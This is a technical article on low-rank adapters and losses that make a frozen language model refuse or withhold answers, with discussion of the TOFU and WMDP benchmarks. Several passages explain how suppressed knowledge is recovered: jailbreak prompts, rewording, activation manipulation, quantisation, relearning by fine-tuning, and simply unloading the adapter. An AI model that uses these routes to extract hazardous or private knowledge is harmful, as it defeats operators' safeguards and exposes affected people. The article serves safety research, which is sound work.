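# Low-rank adapters that make a frozen language model refuse or withhold answers

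## Frozen models, low-rank adapters and the meanings of "reversible"

A low-rank adapter is a small set of trained numbers that an operator adds to a language model without changing the model's own weights. Developers mostly use adapters to fit a model to a task or a style, but an adapter can also train a model to refuse to explain how to build a weapon, or to answer "I don't know" to questions about a private person. Removing the adapter restores the original model and everything it could do before. People use the word "reversible" both when this helps an operator who may want the answers again and when it creates a problem because someone else wants them too.

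### What an adapter changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has probability 0.36, the product of the three. This product is tiny for long answers, even those the model has learned well, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. Here that gives about 0.71, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Training uses the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to raise this sum for the answers the developer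 wants.

To stop a model giving an answer, a developer has to lower the probabilities of that answer's tokens or raise those of other tokens above them, because the model has no separate entry for the fact that could be deleted. If the model always emits its most likely token, a small change in probability can remove the true answer from the output by moving it from first place to second. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) call this an "illusion of forgetting" in *TOFU*, a benchmark that most later work refers to.

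The weights that produce the probabilities sit in large matrices, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), proposed freezing such a matrix, W₀, and training only an addition to it. Written out in full, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, give it, the adapted matrix is

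W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The developer chooses the rank r to be far smaller than d or k. For an input x, A reduces x to r numbers, B turns those into an output vector, and the layer adds this vector to the output of W₀. An adapter of rank 16 can therefore respond to at most 16 independent directions in the input and change the output in at most 16 independent directions. The constant α scales the added vector, and dividing by r saves the developer from retuning that scale for every new rank. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the frozen one.

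A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4096 each, 131,072 together, or 0.78% of the original. The share for a whole model is usually smaller, because developers attach adapters to only some of its matrices. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4, the file they had to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They were adapting models to tasks like summarising conversations, so their results don't show that such a small change is enough to suppress knowledge. But Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, cite earlier experiments in which adapters suppressed knowledge about as well as training all the weights, and sometimes better.

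After training, the operator can keep the adapter in its own file and load or unload it, or merge it by adding the product to W₀.

### Withholding, refusing and no longer having the knowledge

When someone asks a model where a private person was born, the model may still encode the birthplace but reply that it does not know. It may encode the birthplace and decline to answer because the operator has ruled out questions about private people. Or it may not encode the birthplace at all. The user often cannot tell from a single reply which of these is the case.

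Withholding a fact starts from a list of questions and answers, but it can still be unclear what else the model should withhold. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that is to withhold "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Refusing a kind of request starts from a policy, and somebody has to decide what it covers. In their example of help with making bombs, the policy could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. A policy that is too broad leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

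Erasure is different, and it has a precise definition. If a model trained on a dataset D is to lose a part of it, F, the ideal result is the model one would get by training from scratch on D without F. An exact method yields the same distribution of models as this retraining, while an approximate method comes within a stated distance τ of it, measured in the weights or in the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for erasure in this sense. They count training a model to say "I don't know" as a form of alignment.

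Under their definition, a model that refuses every question about F can score zero for reproducing the answers and still be further from the retrained model than one that guesses. This is because a model that never saw F still guesses, and some of its guesses are partly right. The definition also covers more than the answers themselves. If a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model later fails to reproduce those solutions but keeps the general skill it learned from them, the data still influences the model.

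Other papers divide the methods differently. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort them by intention. They classify refusal training and add-on modules over a frozen model as suppression. They classify methods that lower the probability of the original answers by reversing the usual training as removal, although they also report growing evidence that these mostly suppress too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes the two by target, with removal applying to the influence of data on a model's parameters and suppression to information in its outputs. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a general survey, uses "suppression" more narrowly, for methods that leave the underlying model unchanged and intervene only while it runs.

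An adapter fits awkwardly into the survey's scheme, since a developer trains it as one trains weights but leaves the underlying model unchanged. As long as the frozen weights remain intact, the adapter can only suppress knowledge, not erase it, however well the combined model does in tests. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) attach small trained gates, not low-rank adapters, to a frozen model. Under adversarial questioning, the gated model revealed 5.2% of the target knowledge, against 25% for the best competing method, and they conclude that the knowledge is gone and not merely harder to reach. That may fairly describe what a user of the gated model will encounter, but it cannot be true of the frozen model, from which they removed nothing. Once an operator merges an adapter, the weights themselves change, and experiments are needed to tell whether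 the knowledge survived.

### The training loss in outline

To train such an adapter a developer needs examples of two sorts. The forget set holds the questions whose answers are to stop. The retain set holds questions on which the model should behave as before. Many methods add a refusal target, the reply that the adapter should produce in place of the old answer. Most of the losses then fit one pattern:

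L = a·L_suppress + b·L_replace + c·L_retain

The suppression term falls as the original answers to the forget questions become less likely. The replacement term falls as the refusal target becomes more likely on the same questions. The retention term rises when the model gets worse, or merely different, on the retain set. The developer chooses the weights a, b and c and may set one to zero. With an adapter, training lowers the total by adjusting only A and B.

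Maini and colleagues tried four combinations, though as general baselines and not with adapters in particular. One used suppression alone. Another added ordinary training on the retain set. A variant of that one penalised any drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set, which it measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The last had no suppression term: it trained the model to give one of a hundred versions of "I don't know" and to keep its answers on the retain set. (An adapter makes the drift penalty simple to compute, since the original predictions are there whenever the developer switches the adapter off.)

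Each term in the loss addresses a different problem. Without a replacement term, a model that has lost its old answer still has to produce something, and in one example a reply about a novelist's career trailed off into "running running running". Without a retention term, the damage spreads to neighbouring knowledge, and some of it spreads even with one. When Maini and colleagues suppressed 5% of their fictitious authors in Llama-2-7B, with ordinary training on the retain set alongside, performance fell sharply on the other fictitious authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. Without a suppression term, the model may learn to refuse but still be close to giving the old answer. The losses for LoKU and similar methods differ mainly in how strongly they suppress the old answer and when they stop.

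### Who can reverse what

When operators call a suppression reversible, they usually mean that they can choose to restore the old answers by unloading the adapter and running the frozen model alone.

An outsider may also recover the answer against the operator's wishes. According to Yoon and colleagues, it is often enough to reword the question, mix it with others, ask it in another language or jailbreak the model (use prompts built to get round its restrictions). Someone who has the weights can also manipulate the model's internal activations or train it a little further.

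The effect may also be lost without an attack. For example, an operator might suppress some answers, later fine-tune the model on customer-service conversations, and find that the model gives those answers again. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which small amounts of further training exposed supposedly forgotten information. They report the same result for quantisation, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory, again citing earlier work. Recovery is any return of suppressed answers that the operator did not intend, whether through an attack or by accident, and relearning is recovery through further training.

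Clean unloading is not evidence of resistance to recovery, or vice versa. Which property an operator should worry about depends on what other people have access to.

A user who can only send queries cannot unload the adapter, because it and the frozen model stay on the operator's server, so the danger is a clever prompt. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes this kind of access for its main test, where an adversary sees the output tokens and the model's scores for them, but not the model's internals. The paper also proposes giving ordinary users the suppressed model and approved users, such as virologists or security professionals, the unrestricted one. With an adapter, one copy of the frozen model could serve both groups. If the operator lets customers fine-tune through the same interface, though, a customer can try to make the model relearn what was suppressed without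 seeing the weights.

If the operator publishes the merged weights, the person who downloads them has no adapter file to delete or subtract. But they can inspect the activations, quantise the model and train it as much as they like, so the tests that matter are those that use these methods. If the original model is also public, the downloader can use that instead, and merging can protect only knowledge that the operator added after the public release, such as facts from a private fine-tuning set.

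Releasing the base model with the adapter in a separate file gives the weakest protection, because anyone can recover the original model by not loading the adapter. The adapter is then an optional setting, and neither the choice of training loss nor the adapted model's resistance to attack changes that.

### TOFU

Most of the experiments on withholding facts use the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark built by Maini and colleagues. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 writers, with 20 questions and answers about each. Since the writers do not exist, no model can have learned about them in its original training. The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs. For Llama-2-7B this raised ROUGE, a score for overlap with the right answers, from 0.36 to 0.98. The method under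 test then has to suppress 2, 10 or 20 of the writers, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The experimenter also fine-tunes another copy of the model on the remaining writers only. This copy, the retain model, shows how a model behaves if it never learned about the forgotten writers, which is the comparison that the definition of erasure requires. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), the source of LoKU, follows the same procedure with low-rank adapters.

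The main measure rests on the truth ratio. For each question the experimenter takes a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. One invented writer, Carmen Montenegro, works in historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives her genre as romance. The ratio is

R = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the paraphrased right answer)

with every probability adjusted for length as described above. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still favours the truth. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

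The experimenter computes R on every forget question for the suppressed model and the retain model, then compares the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value of this test is the forget quality. A high value means that the test shows no clear difference between the suppressed model and one that never learned the forget set. For Llama-2-7B before any suppression, on the 10% forget set, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Too much suppression also lowers forget quality, because a model that has come to favour the wrong answers differs from the retain model.

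Papers report forget quality together with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores. These are length-adjusted probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained writers, on real authors and on general facts. A single score near zero makes the whole mean low. Some papers also report extraction strength, the share of the original answer's ending that the model still predicts exactly. A lower value means that less of the answer is recoverable in this way.

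None of the four baselines reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 1% forget set, even after ten passes over the data, and on the larger sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable. Later adapters do better, but unevenly. Xiao and colleagues considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original utility. Their best adapter for Llama-2-7B scored −0.7, −5.4 and −1.1 on the 1%, 5% and 10% sets, on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is base ten, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to −1.3, so the test could still easily identify the adapted model on the 5% set.

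TOFU has several limits. The model learns the facts in a short fine-tuning run, and Maini and colleagues say they did not test knowledge from pretraining, which a model may have seen in thousands of documents. The task is to forget whole people rather than single answers about them, and it does not include harmful behaviour. Forget quality is informative only alongside model utility, because a model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities and so score high on forget quality.

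The truth ratio is a bigger problem for adapters that refuse, because it scores answers that the experimenter supplies, whatever the model would have written by itself. A model can reply "I don't know" every time and still give historical fiction a higher probability than romance when made to score both. It then does what its operator wanted but gets a poor forget quality. That result is correct if the adapter is claimed to erase knowledge, but irrelevant if it is only claimed to refuse. Yoon and colleagues criticize the opposite practice in several later papers, which use TOFU's questions without the retain model and count a missing answer as forgetting.

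### WMDP

The other common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy by Li and colleagues, tests for hazardous knowledge that models pick up in pretraining. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, each with four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. One version has 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), and the later public set has 3,668. To avoid publishing a manual, the experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and left out anything they judged sensitive.

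An experimenter shows the model a question and takes the highest-scoring letter among A, B, C and D as its answer. The aim is to reduce accuracy to chance while preserving scores on a general test, usually MMLU, a broad set of academic multiple-choice questions. The forget set is a collection of research papers for biology and a crawl of GitHub for cybersecurity, and it contains none of the benchmark's questions. The retain set is text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues used their own method, CUT, which fine-tunes some of the model's layers to change its internal activations. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%, but accuracy on its virology and computer-security questions fell much further.

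They describe these results as close to random, which is a fair summary, but the biology score is a little further from random than that suggests. Guessing on 1,520 questions would give a score within about one percentage point of 25% two times in three. The biology score of 29.3% is nearly four times as far from 25%, so the model probably still shows some knowledge, unless the correct letters are unevenly spread and it benefits from favouring one. A score far below 25% would also suggest remaining knowledge, because a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if it can identify it.

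Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They grant that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Yoon and colleagues reject the inference from low scores to missing knowledge. WMDP has no clearly defined forget set within the training data and no retrained model to compare with, so they argue that it measures only the suppression of a capability. Their argument is stronger, at least for the test by itself. If an adapter garbled the choice between four letters, accuracy would fall to 25%, but the model might still be able to explain the same material in prose. An adapter that makes the model refuse in prose might not change its multiple-choice answers at all.

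Li and colleagues also looked beyond the answer letters. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaking prompts against a suppressed 34-billion-parameter model. The search had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, but it succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. These results are evidence against the crudest kind of masking, though the search covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and a linear probe detects only information encoded linearly. Neither check involved training the model further. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not prevent relearning by someone who has the weights, and that an accuracy score taken straight after suppression does not reveal this risk.

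## Margin and bounded losses: LoKU and methods with refusal targets

The simplest suppression term, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and lowers the log probability of each token of the unwanted answer. (The name comes from climbing the usual loss instead of descending it.) If y₁ to y_T are the tokens of that answer, the term is

L_GA = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

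and training makes it as low as possible.

### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

This sum has no minimum. Halving a token's probability always lowers its logarithm by 0.69, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 improves the loss as much as a drop from one in a million to one in two million, though a user might notice only the first.

Training by gradient ascent keeps going after the answer is gone because the push against the answer grows as its probability falls. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the answer token has probability p, gradient ascent pushes its logit down in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other logit up in proportion to that token's own probability. The downward push is 0.02 at p = 0.98, 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 0.999 at p = 0.001. *A mean teacher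 algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes vanishing gradients at the start of training and exploding gradients later.

Late training steps cause most of the damage, because the weights that produce the suppressed answer also produce all the model's other answers. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that such models write to the suppression loss having no lower bound, since nothing in that loss rewards keeping any part of the original model. It reports gibberish even when training also includes a retention term.

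In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. On the 1% forget set, model utility stayed at 0.596, but the unwanted answers still had a probability of 0.477. On the 5% set, that probability fell to 0.003, but utility fell to 0.008, leaving the model useless. Adding ordinary training on the retain set raised utility only to 0.453, compared with 0.599 for a model that had never seen the forgotten writers.

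### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one not. For suppression, the preferred reply is "I don't know" and the other is the old answer:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[p(refusal)/p₀(refusal)] − β log[p(answer)/p₀(answer)] )

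Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) explains, NPO leaves out the refusal and keeps only the part about the answer. With ρ for the ratio p(answer)/p₀(answer), and the usual scaling, this gives

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA multiplied by a weight, w = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). At the start, ρ and w are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If β is 0.1 and the answer has twenty tokens, then once each token has fallen to a little under a third of its original probability, ρ is about 10⁻¹⁰ and w is 0.18. Training still lowers the answer's probability at that point, but the weight is less than a fifth of its initial value.

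When β is close to zero, w stays close to 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* says this happens as β increases, but by the formula it happens as β decreases. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) uses SimNPO, a variant that drops p₀ and divides the log probability by the answer's length. Dropping p₀ helps less with an adapter, because the frozen model supplies it.

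NPO avoids the collapse but still does damage. In the 5% test by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, utility after NPO was 0.454 and the probability of the answers was 0.245. Its weight also never reaches zero, and the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked several suppressed models about a well-known incident in Britney Spears's life in 2007. The model trained with NPO made up a sexual scandal, which is arguably worse than the true answer if the purpose was to protect someone's privacy.

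### The inverted hinge loss

LoKU, short for low-rank knowledge unlearning, was an early attempt to fix gradient ascent for adapters in particular. Cha, Cho and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*. They objected that gradient ascent spreads its upward push over the whole vocabulary, when a suppressed token needs only one plausible replacement. Their inverted hinge loss compares the answer token with its strongest competitor, the most likely of all the other tokens. If the answer token has probability p and the competitor q, the loss at that position is

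L_IHL = 1 + p − q

It lies between 0 and 2, so training cannot lower it forever. Differentiating it gives the push on each logit when training descends the loss:

- answer token: −p(1 − p + q)
- strongest competitor: +q(1 − q + p)
- any other token v: +p(v)(p − q)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these pushes must sum to zero, and they do. (The gradient for the other tokens sometimes appears in print with an extra −1 in the bracket, which breaks this rule and must be a slip.)

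For the invented novelist from TOFU who writes historical fiction, the model might give "historical" a probability of 0.6 and "romance" 0.2 early in training. Later, "historical" might fall to 0.1 and "romance" rise to 0.7.

| Stage and token | Probability | Push from gradient ascent | Push from inverted hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, "historical" | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Early, "romance" | 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
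| Early, all others together | 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Late, "historical" | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| Late, "romance" | 0.7 | +0.70 | +0.28 |
| Late, all others together | 0.2 | +0.20 | −0.12 |

Early on, gradient ascent and the inverted hinge loss push the answer token down about equally hard, but the inverted hinge loss gives "romance" 78% of the upward push, compared with half under gradient ascent. Later, when the model would rarely choose the answer token anyway, gradient ascent pushes it down more than twice as hard as before, while the inverted hinge loss pushes less hard.

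Still, the loss doesn't reach zero when "romance" becomes more likely than "historical". An ordinary hinge loss is zero once the preferred option leads by a set margin. Here the margin is effectively 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities, so the loss reaches zero only when the competing word has a probability of 1. With enough training, the model therefore gives a wrong answer with high probability. Ren and colleagues correctly call the loss more controlled and less damaging than gradient ascent, but it doesn't train the model to refuse.

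### What LoKU achieved

Cha and colleagues tested LoKU on passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised in pretraining. They drew 32 passages of 200 tokens at a time and trained until the model reproduced them no better than text it had never seen, for at most 20 passes over the data. They measured the damage by perplexity on the Pile, the text these models were pretrained on. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The adapters had rank 16 and held between 0.7% and 1.6% of the parameters. Every method in this comparison also trained on a retain set.

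| Training method | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.8 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Gradient ascent, adapter | 129.4 | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| Gradient ascent, adapter with Fisher-weighted start | 89.5 | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| Inverted hinge loss, adapter | 32.9 | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| Inverted hinge loss, adapter with Fisher-weighted start (LoKU) | 24.0 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
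| Inverted hinge loss, all weights | 18.1 | 11.0 | 10.7 |

Changing the loss made a larger difference than changing the adapter's starting weights, and cut its perplexity by more than half in all three models. But an adapter with the ordinary random start learned slowly under the new loss. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model it used all 20 passes, which the Fisher-weighted start reduced to 13. The same start made results worse on the two larger models when combined with gradient ascent, presumably because it only made the damage happen sooner.

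LoKU was the best of the adapters on this measure but did not match training all the weights with the inverted hinge loss. Cha and colleagues also found that adapters on the query and value matrices, the usual places in the attention layers, could not meet the forgetting criterion within 20 passes, while adapters on the feed-forward layers succeeded much more often.

On TOFU, with Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, every method easily forgot 1% of the writers. On the 5% and 10% sets, gradient ascent quickly lost utility, with or without a retention term. The inverted hinge loss kept utility almost level, and Fisher-weighted initialization made it forget fast enough to approach the retain model. In some runs on the 10% set, LoKU overshot, and forget quality peaked and then fell. One would expect this from a loss that keeps strengthening a wrong answer after it has become more likely than the right one,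 though Cha and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the starting weights. They also note that in practice an operator would have no retain model for judging when to stop.

### Unloading LoKU does not restore the original weights

An operator can usually undo an adapter by removing it, but LoKU is an exception. Its Fisher-weighted initialization puts part of the original matrix W in the adapter, whereas an ordinary adapter starts with BA equal to zero.

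To choose that piece, Cha and colleagues estimate how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions on the forget set. They use the empirical Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the training loss with respect to that weight. They divide it by the same quantity for the retain set, so a high ratio marks a weight that matters mostly for the forget set. They then find the two thin matrices B\* and A\* whose product best approximates W, counting errors more heavily in rows with high ratios. Because they use one importance value per row instead of one per weight, they can solve this directly with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ranked by strength.

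The adapter starts as B\*A\*. So that the model behaves as before at the start, they subtract the same product from the stored matrix:

W\* = W − B\*A\*

Training then changes the adapter BA, and the model runs with W\* + BA. Unloading the adapter leaves W\*, not W. For a single entry, suppose the original weight was 0.80 and 0.30 of it was moved into the adapter, leaving 0.50 in the base. If training reduces the adapter's share to 0.10, the suppressed model uses 0.60. Removing the adapter then gives 0.50, not the original 0.80.

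An operator who wants to restore the original therefore has to keep a copy of W, or keep B\* and A\* and add their product back. Alternatively, the operator can leave W untouched and store the total change, BA − B\*A\*, as an ordinary adapter of twice the rank, because the change has rank at most 2r. A rank-16 LoKU adapter would become a rank-32 adapter, and unloading it would leave the original W.

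An outsider who receives W\* and the trained adapter in separate files cannot recover W just by leaving the adapter out, but W\* may still contain the knowledge.

### A margin against a refusal

None of this produces "I don't know", because the inverted hinge loss supplies only the nearest wrong token. The obvious change is to put a chosen refusal where the competitor was and to require that it beat the old answer by a set amount, m. If the lead is smaller than m, the loss equals the shortfall, and if the lead is large enough the loss is zero:

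L = max(0, m − [log p(refusal | x) − log p(answer | x)]) + c·L_retain

This formula is an illustration built from standard parts and does not come from a particular paper. It works best with mean log probabilities per token, because a refusal and an answer usually differ in length and a sum would penalise the longer one.

Suppose the margin m is 2 and, before training, the mean log probability per token is −1.2 for the refusal and −0.4 for the answer. As geometric means, these are probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.67 per token. The refusal's lead is −1.2 − (−0.4) = −0.8, so the margin part of the loss is 2 − (−0.8) = 2.8. If training changes the mean log probabilities to −0.3 and −3.0, or about 0.74 and 0.05 per token, the refusal leads by 2.7. This part of the loss is then 0 because the lead is greater than 2.

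While the loss is positive, each step combines ordinary training on the refusal with gradient ascent on the answer, both at full strength. Once the margin is met, the example contributes nothing and only the retention term remains. If the retention term moves the answer back inside the margin, training on the example resumes. NSRU, an adapter method for refusing chosen questions, does not cap its objective, while a study of training on two timescales bounds the suppression.

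DPO is similar to the margin loss but uses a smooth curve instead of a hinge. It also measures how far the refusal and the answer have each moved from the frozen model, whereas the margin loss requires a fixed lead wherever the model started. Plain refusal training, which *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* defines as cross-entropy on the words "I don't know", has no term for the answer.

A zero loss does not guarantee a refusal. If the mean log probability per token is −5 for the refusal and −8 for the answer, the margin is met, but the model will probably write something else. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the opening token, which largely determines what follows. If an eight-token refusal has a mean of −0.3 and the whole total of −2.4 falls on the opening token, the model begins the refusal only 9% of the time, although the rest would then follow with certainty. The loss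 also covers only the training set's wording of the answer, not paraphrases of it.

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the margin m by comparison with a model that never saw the forget set. At each token, they measure how far the right answer leads its strongest competitor and penalise any lead larger than the comparison model's. Their method, Margin Calibration, is the closest published method to the refusal margin, and they also train it with low-rank adapters. However, it has no refusal target, and its penalty is a smooth curve, so the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero.

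Yin and colleagues tested 14 suppression methods on three sizes of Llama 3, and in 41 of 42 cases the correct answer kept a larger margin than in the comparison model. They attribute this to many losses having a gradient that vanishes as a token's probability approaches zero, so the retention term determines where training settles. NPO behaves this way, and by their definition so does the inverted hinge loss, because its gradient on the answer token is at most twice that token's probability. A capped loss therefore protects the rest of the model partly by suppressing the answer less, and their own remedy lowered performance on retained material.

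### A bounded pull towards a refusal: JensUn++

JensUn++, the method of Peleg and colleagues, also trains towards a fixed refusal but has no margin. At each position it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions and a distribution with all its probability on the desired refusal token. This divergence compares two distributions with their average and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. If the refusal token has a probability of 0.001, ordinary cross-entropy is 6.9, but the divergence is just under 0.69.

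The bound makes the gradient weak when the refusal is very unlikely. For a refusal token with probability 0.001, a unit gradient step on the divergence raises the logit by about 0.003, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy. So it helps to choose a refusal that the model might give anyway. Peleg and colleagues asked each original model about things it could not know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular morning, and used its typical reply. For Llama this was "I am unable to verify this information." They added "Unfortunately," to the start because without it some of the targeted answers remained.

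The method puts half the total weight on the opening token because the averaged margin loss can fail. Half the training examples begin with the refusal. The others begin with part of the old answer and then switch to the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to reveal the answer. The retention term uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions on retained questions close to the original ones, and a scaling factor keeps the forget and retain gradients similar in size.

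JensUn++ was tested on 25 facts about each of four real subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model did not reveal it in response to any reworded, reversed or indirect question. Llama-3.2-3B originally revealed 95% of the facts. After JensUn++ training on the four subjects in turn, it revealed 3%, and none of its replies were gibberish. With JensUn, the earlier version from *Unlearning That Lasts*, it revealed 14%, and 77% of its replies were gibberish. JensUn++ lowered accuracy on questions about facts the model was meant to keep from 53.2% to 51.6%. On the questions closest to the forgotten subjects, such as the date of the shuttle Challenger's first flight, accuracy fell further, from 44.0% to 38.7%. A Ministral model's accuracy on these closely related questions fell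 from 38.7% to 29.3%.

With any loss that has a refusal target, a very low training loss can be a poor guide to how the model will respond to other prompts. When Peleg and colleagues left out the examples that begin with part of the old answer, the training loss fell below one millionth and the model gave the refusal almost perfectly on the training prompts. Yet it still revealed 48% of the Challenger facts under some form of question. When they included those examples, it revealed none.

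Peleg and colleagues appear to have trained all the weights. They describe updating the model itself, and they used learning rates of a few millionths, whereas Cha and colleagues used about one ten-thousandth for their adapters. One could in principle train an adapter with the same loss, but the results do not show that a low-rank adapter would work as well.

### Stopping at uncertainty: BLADE

BLADE trains only adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attach the adapters to all the attention and feed-forward projection matrices. At rank 16, the adapters make up about 0.2% of a seven-billion-parameter model.

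Its suppression term does not mention the old answer's probability, or a refusal. It raises the entropy H of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread over the vocabulary, until it reaches a chosen share τ of the maximum:

L_forget = average over tokens of max(0, τ log V − H)

V is the vocabulary size. If V is 32,000 and τ is 0.5, the gradient from a position is exactly zero once the model is as uncertain as it would be when choosing evenly among 179 tokens. The margin loss also has zero gradient once the refusal leads by m.

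BLADE sets a limit on the retain loss rather than applying a fixed penalty. Before each forgetting step, it takes a few training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. The forgetting step then includes a penalty with a multiplier λ, which rises quickly whenever the retain loss exceeds the limit and falls slowly afterwards. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the increase permanent, though their rule lets λ decline.

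On the 5% TOFU set with Llama-3.2-1B, BLADE strongly suppressed the forgotten answers, reducing their probability to 0.015 and their ROUGE score to 0.054, with almost no loss of utility (0.597). The model retrained without the forgotten writers, which is the ideal result, had a probability of 0.127 and a ROUGE score of 0.383. The composite score keeps rising as these two values fall, even below the retrained model's levels, so it gives BLADE 0.800 and the retrained model 0.676. Because it ranks BLADE above the ideal result, the composite score cannot be measuring erasure.

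BLADE also had the best composite score on passages from the Harry Potter books (0.818, against 0.753 for the next best) but came second on BBC news articles. It resisted most rewordings and jailbreaks well, though it weakened when an attacker trained the model on the forget data.

The adapter itself seems to have helped. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained all the weights instead on the Harry Potter task, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.658 to 0.306. In LoKU's results, by contrast, training all the weights did less damage than training an adapter, so the adapter's advantage evidently depends on the rest of the method. Replacing the entropy term also ruined the results. Gradient ascent destroyed retained knowledge, while NPO preserved it but left nearly all the memorised text in place. A loss on the gap between logits reduced every score to zero, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues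 describe the method it comes from as unbounded, so this is no evidence against a capped margin. Each of these variants was run only once.

BLADE does not control how the model replies to forget questions. Its judge model checked those replies for leaked facts but graded reply quality only on retained questions. A model that chooses among many tokens with nearly equal probabilities may write nonsense, and an operator who wants a polite refusal would have to add a replacement term.

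### Training on contradictions: LUNE

In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also freeze the original model and train only adapters, but they use an even simpler loss. They write a false or contradictory answer to each question, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and train on it with ordinary cross-entropy. The loss has no separate suppression or retention term. The true answer becomes less likely only because the false one becomes more likely, and the gradient shrinks as the false answer's probability approaches 1.

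The paper describes the false answers as "negative examples" whose probability falls during training, but under its equation training raises that probability. The procedure and examples fit the equation, not this description.

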